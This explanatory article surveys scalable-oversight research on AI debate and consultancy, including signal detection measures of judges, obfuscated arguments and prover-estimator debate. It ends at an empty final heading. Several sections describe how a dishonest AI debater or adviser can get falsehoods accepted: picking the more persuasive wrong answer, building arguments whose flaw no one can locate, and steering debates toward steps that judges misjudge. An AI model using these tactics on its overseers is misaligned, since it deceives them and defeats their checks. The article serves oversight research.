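# Why some false answers are easier to defend than others in AI oversight

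## Debate, consultancy and errors that depend on the answer

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems when the supervisor cannot check their answers alone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn much of their behaviour from ratings. A person or another model scores an answer, and training makes answers of the high-scoring kind more common. If the rater cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct, training rewards answers for looking correct. In debate and consultancy, AI systems argue in front of the rater, who becomes a judge. The judge still makes mistakes, and they may be spread evenly or concentrated. A judge who is right 80% of the time may err equally often on every kind of question, or may do very well on most kinds and fail on one nearly every time. In the second case, a system trained to win can exploit that weakness.

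Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by what a human can do with them. People can perform some tasks, so a system can learn those by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge. In the third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for a human to notice. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. They proposed debate for this third group.

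Experiments have to create such a judge artificially. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this by withholding information. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 6,000 words or word-pieces, and the judge had to answer a hard comprehension question about it without having read it. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that several later studies also use. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. This gap in ability is closer to the situation people worry about. It is also harder to overcome, because the debaters can't resolve the question by quoting a hidden text.

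### How the protocols run

Debate in its original form has five steps.

1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

Once the debates have trained the system, a user can stop at step 2 and take its answer. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

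In most experiments, researchers choose one correct and one wrong answer in advance and assign one to each debater. In the study by Michael and colleagues, whose main debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, the judge first stated a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This formula rewards honest probabilities and slightly penalizes delay. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a more rigid format with language models. Both sides wrote at the same time for three rounds, with 150 words per argument, and a tool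 marked which quotations appeared in the story. They also tried an interactive form in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round.

In consultancy, a single adviser replaces the two debaters. The adviser argues for an answer, and the judge questions the adviser for some rounds before deciding. The adviser gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge reads about as much as in a debate. In the assigned form, the experimenter picks the adviser's answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this form as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful to raters who cannot tell whether it is.

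Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should replace this baseline with a stronger and more informative one, open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own answer and justifies it. The adviser's reward equals the probability the judge then gives to that answer, so with enough training it learns to pick whichever answer it can make more convincing. In a reply to the post, one of the researchers behind the 50/50 design agreed that it was not meant for answering questions in practice, and defended it as a way to measure supervision. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, and that score would not measure the quality of the supervision. This defence seems right, but it means that results from assigned consultancy describe a judge facing far more wrong answers than a decent adviser would choose.

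The phrase "the answer it chose itself" can mean two things. Roger's adviser chooses an answer for its persuasiveness. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues instead kept only those of their existing consultancy runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so their adviser argues for what it apparently believes. They built open debate the same way, with one debater defending the model's own answer and an opponent required to defend the other.

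In proposer-critic debate, the judge evaluates only one answer. In the version used by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer solves a problem, and the critic reads the solution and records whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The critic is free to agree, and both sides can win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead made the two sides compete for reward. They sampled the judge eight times per solution and split the reward in proportion to the votes, so if six votes favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In some runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still rose with every judge vote against the solution.

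| Protocol | Who argues | Who picks the answer | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two opponents | Usually the experimenter | Which of two answers is right |
| Consultancy, assigned | One adviser | The experimenter, wrong half the time | Whether to side with the adviser |
| Open consultancy | One adviser | The adviser | Whether to side with the adviser |
| Proposer-critic debate | A proposer and a critic | The proposer | Whether to accept the answer |

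### Three asymmetries that are easy to confuse

Khan and colleagues and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues both measured whether the side defending the correct answer to a question wins more often than the side defending a wrong one. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and treated each model as two players, one defending correct answers and the other defending wrong ones. In both studies, the models had higher ratings when defending correct answers. Debate needs this advantage to work, but the advantage is an average over questions. Even when it is well above zero, the correct side can still lose on some of them.

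**One falsehood against another.** Wrong answers can be compared across questions to see which ones win when debaters defend them. Khan and colleagues noted in passing that a debater's win rate depends partly on which answers it is given, because some are easier to defend, so they had the two debaters swap sides and averaged the results. This is the correct way to rank debaters, but it averages away the differences between answers, which matter for finding out where a judge will fail. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the debate research programme, Bowman (2023) asked whether human judges have blind spots that practice can't remove, meaning topics or types of argument on which they keep making errors at a high rate. He thought such blind spots could undermine the whole approach and that there was little evidence on them.

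Open consultancy shows why it matters that some falsehoods are easier to defend than others. According to Roger's analysis, the trained adviser gives the right answer on a question exactly when the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood. When the case for the falsehood is more convincing, a deceptive adviser can be wrong every time, whereas assigned consultancy would be right half the time by chance. So if falsehood is slightly more convincing than truth on a class of questions, a slight weakness in the judge can become a systematic error that recurs on every question of that kind instead of averaging out.

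Some judges accept answers too readily, whether they are right or wrong. A commenter on Roger's post pointed out that one can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who hears them separately, from two advisers, may accept both. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two answers, so the probabilities of accepting each must add up to one, whereas in consultancy they can add up to anything between zero and two. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found something close to this double acceptance in open consultancy, where the adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the correct answer or the wrong one.

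A two-answer debate therefore cannot show a difference between how often judges accept falsehoods and how often they reject truths, because every wrong verdict does both. An asymmetry can appear only if the questions are also labelled in some other way, such as by whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", or whether it is the intuitive one.

Suppose a judge hears 200 debates over yes/no questions. The true answer is "yes" in 100 of them and "no" in the other 100. The judge gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. Overall accuracy is 75%, and the 50 wrong verdicts are 50 accepted falsehoods and 50 rejected truths. Nothing looks lopsided until someone sorts the verdicts by label. Then it turns out that a false "yes" wins 40% of the time and a false "no" only 10%. The truth beats the falsehood in both groups, so the truth-against-falsehood comparison looks healthy too. (The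 split does not by itself explain the difference. The judge may lean towards "yes", or the "no" questions may just be harder.)

Bowman's version of debate lets judges avoid the forced choice. He wanted them to stay at 50-50 whenever neither side had made a full case, even if one side had plainly argued better, and he was content for many debates to end undecided if the decided ones came out right. A judge who stays undecided does not accept a false answer, but it is less clear whether judges would hold back on the questions where they are weakest, since people seldom feel unsure where they have a blind spot.

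### Counting the errors

When a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, four things can happen. A table of the four is a confusion matrix.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise it:

- False acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all wrong answers
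- False rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all correct answers

The false acceptance rate is the number of wrong answers accepted, divided by the total number of wrong answers rather than the total number of accepted answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines the same pair of rates for individual items on a marking checklist rather than for whole answers.

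A judge can lower either rate at the expense of the other just by becoming stricter or more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights, separates that general readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The theory supposes that each answer, together with the arguments for it, leaves the judge with some impression of how well supported it is. Correct answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The judge accepts whatever lies above a threshold. Write H for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F for the false acceptance rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

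d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the judge's average impression of correct answers and its average impression of wrong ones. When d' is zero, the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. A negative c means the judge accepts answers with little support, and a positive c means it requires a lot.

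The measures are cleanly separate only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width. Researchers can test this assumption with graded verdicts, ranging from "definitely wrong" to "definitely correct", but not with a single pair of rates.

Signs and terms also vary between papers, sometimes in ways that reverse the meaning. Some authors leave out the minus sign in c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, treats a problem in the work as the signal to detect, so a more negative c means the judge rejects more readily, and a "false alarm" means rejecting correct work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention as the formulas above, in which a correct answer is the signal and a false alarm means accepting a wrong one.

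### Two judges with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical judges review the same 1,000 answers, half of them correct. Judge A accepts 75% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Judge B accepts 95% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 500) | 375 | 475 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 500) | 125 | 225 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
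| d' | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| c | 0 | −0.76 |

For Judge A, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d' is 1.35 and c is zero. For Judge B, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.45) is −0.126, so d' is 1.77 and c is −0.76. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 50 points for both judges, so they would tie in an assigned consultancy experiment, which averages the judge's accuracy over correct and wrong assignments.

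Judge B is still more dangerous than Judge A when wrong answers must not pass. It accepts 225 wrong answers, while Judge A accepts 125, and wrong answers make up 32% of everything it accepts, compared with 25% for Judge A. Its higher d' does not prevent this, because d' describes what a judge could do with a different threshold. If Judge B became strict enough to accept only 25% of wrong answers, it would still accept about 86% of the correct ones and would outperform Judge A.

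How much this matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Judge A is preferable whenever a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. In training it usually does because, as Elasky and colleagues explain, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

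The choice between the judges is less obvious when most answers are correct. In the open consultancy runs of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the advisers chose correctly on 88% of the questions that came with a hidden text. With a similar share of correct answers, Judge B would be about 90% accurate and Judge A still 75%, and Judge A would be the better choice only if a false acceptance did more than about seven times as much harm as a false rejection. Judge B is probably better for a homework helper. It is probably the wrong choice for approving code that will run a hospital's drug pumps, even though its 90% accuracy would make it look safe.

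Other sensible single-number scores rank the two judges differently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four cells of the confusion matrix and runs from −1 to 1. On the balanced set it is 0.50 for Judge A and 0.55 for Judge B, the lenient judge. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and averages the two. It is 0.75 for Judge A and 0.74 for Judge B. Anyone who cares about wrong answers getting through has to look at the false acceptance rate itself.

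The protocol can also reverse the ranking. A judge who compares a correct answer with a wrong one side by side needs no threshold and can pick whichever seems better supported. Under the equal-width assumption, Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for converting d' into accuracy on such comparisons gives about 83% for Judge A and 89% for Judge B. These figures leave out any effect of the debaters attacking each other. They also assume that the judge has no prior leaning towards either answer, which is false when a judge favours "yes" or the intuitive option.

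Real judges move from the first pattern towards the second. Cai and colleagues showed 14 AI models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without a plausible explanation. With the explanations, the models' average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, while the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The models became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, with no clear change in d'. One model, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

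## What theory says about which falsehoods can be refuted

A judge's threshold affects how many wrong answers get through, but which ones do depends largely on whether an opponent can show the judge what is wrong with them. Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that opponents usually can: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not prove this for people, and called it an empirical question for each setting. They hoped that if the claim holds, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

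The claim assumes that the judge gets small questions right, which matters because a debate narrows until one of them decides it. It also assumes that the judge will rule against a debater over a single exposed falsehood, even if the rest of that debater's case was persuasive. Michael and colleagues explain that this rule makes lying a losing strategy when lies are easier to refute than truths. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find the rule unnatural. A judge may still side with a debater who made a moving point, even after the opponent has refuted that debater's weaker one.

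They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other debater's reply may depend on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects. They thought debate works above some level of judging ability, but left open whether people reach that level.

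### Showing an error and showing that there is none

A single input that makes a program fail is enough to show that the program has a bug. No comparably short evidence can show that it has no bug, because there could be one in any part the judge has not looked at. The same is true of flaws in proofs and loopholes in contracts.

Debate deals with this by making the opponent do the searching. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a quick procedure H that answers yes or no. A single adviser can win the judge's approval on a question q if

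∃x. H(q, x)

which means that there is some statement x that the judge can check and approve. With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

Alice, the first debater, needs a statement x that survives every possible reply y from Bob, the second debater. The judge only has to check one reply, because Bob wants to win and will pick his best. If it fails, the judge can assume that the others would fail too.

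Longer exchanges can narrow a large claim to a small one. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice says there are 169, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 in the lower half and 73 in the upper, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds.

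With arguments like this one, Irving and colleagues showed that perfectly played debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If that carried over to real debates, a false "there is no error" would be no easier to defend than any other lie. But Bob wins the counting debate only if he knows which half Alice got wrong. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always knows. A real opponent might be sure that the total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

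### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is false but neither can find the step that makes it false. People in practice debates could apparently build such an argument for every physics question they had been using.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the opponent as no better than random guessing at finding the flaw. Checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time, and an even chance of finding it requires checking 500. If a judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound and then sees 20 good steps, that confidence should rise only to 50.5%.

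Checking works much better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. When an argument fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, the same 20 checks expose a failed argument at least 88% of the time. If only ten steps are wrong, the checks find an error about 18% of the time. So the falsehoods to worry about are the ones with long supporting arguments that a single hidden error can break.

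Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still say that it has none, and split this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false could use that ability to find the factors, and RSA encryption relies on how hard they are to find. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. The physics arguments worried them more, because nothing about those looked suspicious.

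The method for building such an argument doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the flaw is. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the opponent attacks a true claim, the dishonest debater is defending something true. Any false claims the opponent doesn't challenge become premises for the wrong answer.

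The judge needs a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. In *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work at OpenAI in late 2019, the rule was to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not exhibit a flaw. Under this rule, the judge accepts a false claim that an argument has no error if the opponent cannot point to the error. The opposite rule is to distrust a long argument whenever the opponent insists that it has a flaw somewhere. A dishonest opponent can then get the judge to reject a true conclusion, because the judge has reason to doubt long honest arguments too. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 37% sure that all the steps hold.

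*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids relying on the opponent's ability to search. It requires the honest debater to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The judge then needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

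### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the opponent's job easier by no longer requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states how likely he thinks each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
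4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice scores when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. In most rounds, Bob's earlier probability is compared with his later ones, and in the last round it is compared with the human judgement. The points at stake grow each round, so one late success can outweigh earlier losses.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim, which needs all ten, a probability of zero. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where Bob is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same strategy in the next round, he will be off by only about one, so she earns almost nothing. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to guess the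 false subclaim and would have lost nine times out of ten.

Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are sound and he says one of them is false, his probability for each subclaim is still off by only ten points. Honest provers can therefore count on winning only with stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of coming out opposite to the truth whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of doing so.

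Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable and someone overturns 100 of the 400 at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, overturning one at random gives each a one-in-ten chance of being overturned and is certain to refute the conclusion, so ρ is 10, the maximum for ten subclaims. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the drug and 1,000 for the claim that needs every subclaim. For the second claim, debate is therefore no better than checking its 1,000 final steps at random.

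The condition excludes arguments that are correct but delicate, such as mathematical proofs, where everything depends on every step. If a true claim has only delicate arguments in its favour, the protocol rejects it, because it cannot tell them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving proofs to Lean, a program that checks them mechanically. False claims lose on average whether or not their arguments are stable, so the protocol accepts some false rejections to prevent false acceptances. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability differently. The 2026 version corrects it.)

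Two features of the theorem matter for uneven errors. First, it limits the share of wrong answers across a whole mix of questions, so a 5% limit still allows every answer to be wrong in a class that makes up 5% of the mix. Second, Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice when she splits claims into a few parts, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

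*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) removes the first limitation with a protocol that works on every question, not just on average. Whenever Alice gives a wrong answer, the protocol catches her with probability ρ^−d. With three levels (d = 3), that is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 1,000 when ρ is 10. The protocol can catch any class of falsehood, but it needs far more computation to catch those that rest on delicate arguments.

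It is less clear that training would find the strategies these proofs describe. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using two copies of a very small language model (one billion parameters). The two settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size was not the only cause, but that is hard to establish with models this weak. The proof allows for such a failure. It shows that a good estimator exists by describing how to build one, but the procedure needs the true answers, so nobody can run it.

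### When one side has more to show

A false answer can win even when every statement in the debate is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which debaters can only reveal facts, one per turn, and the judge can verify them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why the debater chose it. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact without the other's help, the truth wins. If they have even one turn fewer, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

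Some questions are "unfair" to the honest debater. Suppose the question is whether ten features are all present, and they are. The honest debater must show all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the honest debater has five turns and can show one feature in each, five features remain unshown. A judge who gives each of those an independent, even chance of being present will give the true answer a probability of 1 in 32.

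In this case the false answer is "something is missing", and it wins because nobody asks what is missing. A more sceptical judge would reason that if a feature were missing, the opponent would have shown its absence. Economists call this a disclosure game. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers sellers who can prove facts about their goods or withhold them, but cannot lie about them. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, sellers do best to disclose. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) applies similar reasoning to debates with room for only a few arguments, where the listener can learn something from the counterargument that a debater fails to make.

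A judge can draw such conclusions only if the debater could have shown the missing fact. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless for deciding whether a coin landed heads if nobody can reveal the coin. Their experiment with images of handwritten digits had a milder form of this problem, because the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and took turns revealing three pixels each, and the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

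Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the likely cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, which kept the honest debater from refuting a lie by showing where ink was missing. The best proof that a digit is not an 8, for example, is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

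Short debates also favour the side with the strongest individual facts. Kovařík and Carey show that when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and debaters do best by using their strongest facts first. Suppose the truth has twelve facts in its favour that each double the odds, and the falsehood has three that each multiply them by eight. All the evidence together favours the truth by 8 to 1, but after three turns each, the judge favours the falsehood by 64 to 1. The odds are even after nine turns each, and the judge favours the truth only from the tenth.

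They describe two other ways for a debate to go wrong. In one, a debater uses single turns to raise doubts that each take several turns to answer, until the judge runs out of patience. In the other, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. This suggests that if swapping the speaking order changes the result a lot, the result is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

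### When the judge is wrong at the last step

Proofs about debate need a way to represent human judgement. In their 2024 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. A large question splits into a tree of smaller ones, and the debate follows one path down to a leaf, a question small enough to ask a person.

The model allows for random error, in that the oracle's answer may vary independently each time the judge consults it. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer reduces this kind of error. If people answer a leaf question correctly 80% of the time, a majority of 15 people will be right 99.6% of the time. But if a question misleads people, so that only 20% get it right, the majority will be wrong 99.6% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as one remedy for belief bias, but this can work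 only where people do not share the bias.

Debate can make a shared error more important than its frequency suggests. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, and people reliably misjudge ten of them. A randomly chosen leaf has a 1% chance of being one they misjudge. But a dishonest debater who knows where those leaves are and can influence the debate's path can steer toward them. The opponent can narrow the dispute perfectly and still lose, because the judge examines the false step and approves it.

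The theorems define the correct answer in terms of the oracle's answers, so if people misjudge a leaf, the theorems guarantee that the system will agree with the mistake. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed "good human input" as a separate assumption when it sketched a safety argument based on debate in 2025. The team restricted the sketch to questions about AI research on which it expected people to have less systematic bias, and excluded value judgements. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols, although some proposed debate rules tolerate a bounded share of wrong judgements.

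### Which false answers should be easy to defend

These results predict that the following kinds of false answer will do unusually well, but not how large any of the effects should be with real judges.

| False answer | When it should survive | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no error" | The work is long, errors are few, and unrefuted arguments stand | Arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong |
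| "There is an error somewhere" | The judge accepts a general doubt, and the truth needs every step | Making the critic name the step |
| An answer that only an absence or a hidden fact could refute | The rules or the situation keep that fact from the judge | Letting debaters show it |
| An answer with a few striking facts behind it | The debate is short, and the truth rests on many small facts | More turns |
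| An answer that people already believe, or that depends on a step they misjudge | Judges share the mistake | Judges who do not share it |

A rule change that makes the falsehood in one of the first two rows easier to refute may make the other harder to refute. A false claim that "there is an error" should be the easiest falsehood to refute if the judge requires a location and can check it, but it becomes much harder to refute if the judge accepts "somewhere in there" as an answer.

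The theory gives no reason why a false "yes" should be easier to defend than a false "no". "Is this proof valid?" and "Does this proof contain an error?" are about the same fact, but for a flawed proof the false answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. An experimenter could therefore ask the judge both questions about the same flawed proofs. If the claim that there is no error has the advantage under both wordings, the likely cause is that the flaw is hard to find. If "yes" has the advantage under both wordings, the judge has a bias that the structure of the evidence does not explain.

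## Persuasion and lie-detection research

People tend to believe whoever is speaking, which psychologists call truth bias. The structure of the evidence does not explain this bias. The deception researcher Levine defines it as presuming that another person is honest regardless of whether they are, and measures it as the share of all messages that a listener judges honest.

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some people make true or false statements, and strangers judge which are which. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

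Levine, Park and McCornack documented this gap in 1999 under the name "veracity effect". Because of it, a judge's accuracy depends on how often people lie to the judge:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's averages, a judge would be right 60% of the time when nine in ten statements are true and 48% of the time when nine in ten are lies, despite being equally good at spotting a lie in both cases. The gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies may be wider than these averages suggest. Bond and DePaulo cite an earlier review of nine studies that found 67% accuracy on truths and 44% on lies.

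If a truth counts as a correct answer and a lie as a wrong one, the judges' false acceptance rate is 53%. The averages give a c of about −0.18 and a d' of about 0.20, compared with a d' of 1.35 for the hypothetical Judge A. These judges are lenient, but their bigger problem is that they can barely tell lies from truths. If they lost their lenient bias, they would judge about 54% of both truths and lies correctly, and their overall accuracy would not change.

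Truth bias, a general readiness to believe what others say, matters most when a judge has a single adviser, because the judge can just believe the adviser. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) suggests that language models acting as judges have even more of this bias than people do. In a debate, the judge can't believe both speakers, so the bias helps neither side.

The lie-detection judges also had little evidence, because they met each speaker briefly, heard nobody contradict the speaker, and often could not check the facts. Bond and DePaulo think people look for a stereotypical liar who fidgets and avoids eye contact, and they found that speakers who badly want to be believed look more deceptive. A judge reading text from an AI system cannot observe such behavior and has to rely on the argument.

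Liars seem to underestimate how often they will be believed. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California San Diego each recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and were paid to be convincing. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers did little better than chance at telling them apart. The feeling that lies are hard to defend is therefore weak evidence that they are.

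### When the truth can be demonstrated

When someone argues for an answer to a mathematical puzzle, the listener can check the argument instead of trusting the speaker. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) studied problems that have "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". On such problems, one group member with the right answer is often enough to persuade the rest, a pattern researchers call "truth wins".

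To convince a group, a member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The group must share a way of settling the matter, such as arithmetic, and the other members must be able to recognise a correct solution that they could not find themselves. *The more the merrier?* explains that when they can't, the majority may never be persuaded, and a correct member is likely to need allies.

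Group discussion can greatly improve performance on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 10% to 20% of people get it right alone, but in one well-known experiment 70% to 80% did after discussing it in small groups.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether an argument can change someone's answer without a persuasive person behind it. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. After answering, each student read a written justification from an earlier participant. Students who had been wrong and read an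 argument for the right answer switched in 45% of cases. No student who had been right switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

The correct answer had a clear advantage here, even though the false one was intuitive. Still, the false answer persisted in 55% of cases despite a correct argument that takes a few seconds to check. The arguments for the wrong answers came from people who had made an honest mistake, and a skilled advocate might have been more persuasive.

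Confidence is the main rival explanation for why groups do well, since people who are right also tend to be more confident. Trouche and colleagues describe an older experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave the right answer, while 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong gave the wrong one (though in some of these the other partner may have been wrong too). Trouche and colleagues reply that someone who is right by luck cannot explain the answer and so should not be expected to convince anyone. They found that people whose justifications showed real understanding nearly always convinced their groups, even if someone else was more confident.

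Discussion helps less when people are judging an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. For example, many people call it valid to argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* compared groups with individuals on such arguments. The groups did better, but the gain was modest, much smaller than on the card task, and belief bias fell only slightly. Both kinds of problem have answers settled by logic, but they differ in whether the wrong answer already looks right to everyone in the group.

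A debate protocol can supply some of the conditions for truth to win. It gives the honest debater a motive and several turns, and it ensures that somebody argues for the truth. In ordinary groups, a lone member who has the right answer but little confidence may keep quiet. But no protocol can give the honest debater the ability to demonstrate the right answer, or the judge the ability to recognise it. An obfuscated argument takes away the debater's ability to demonstrate it.

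### Language models arguing for true and false claims

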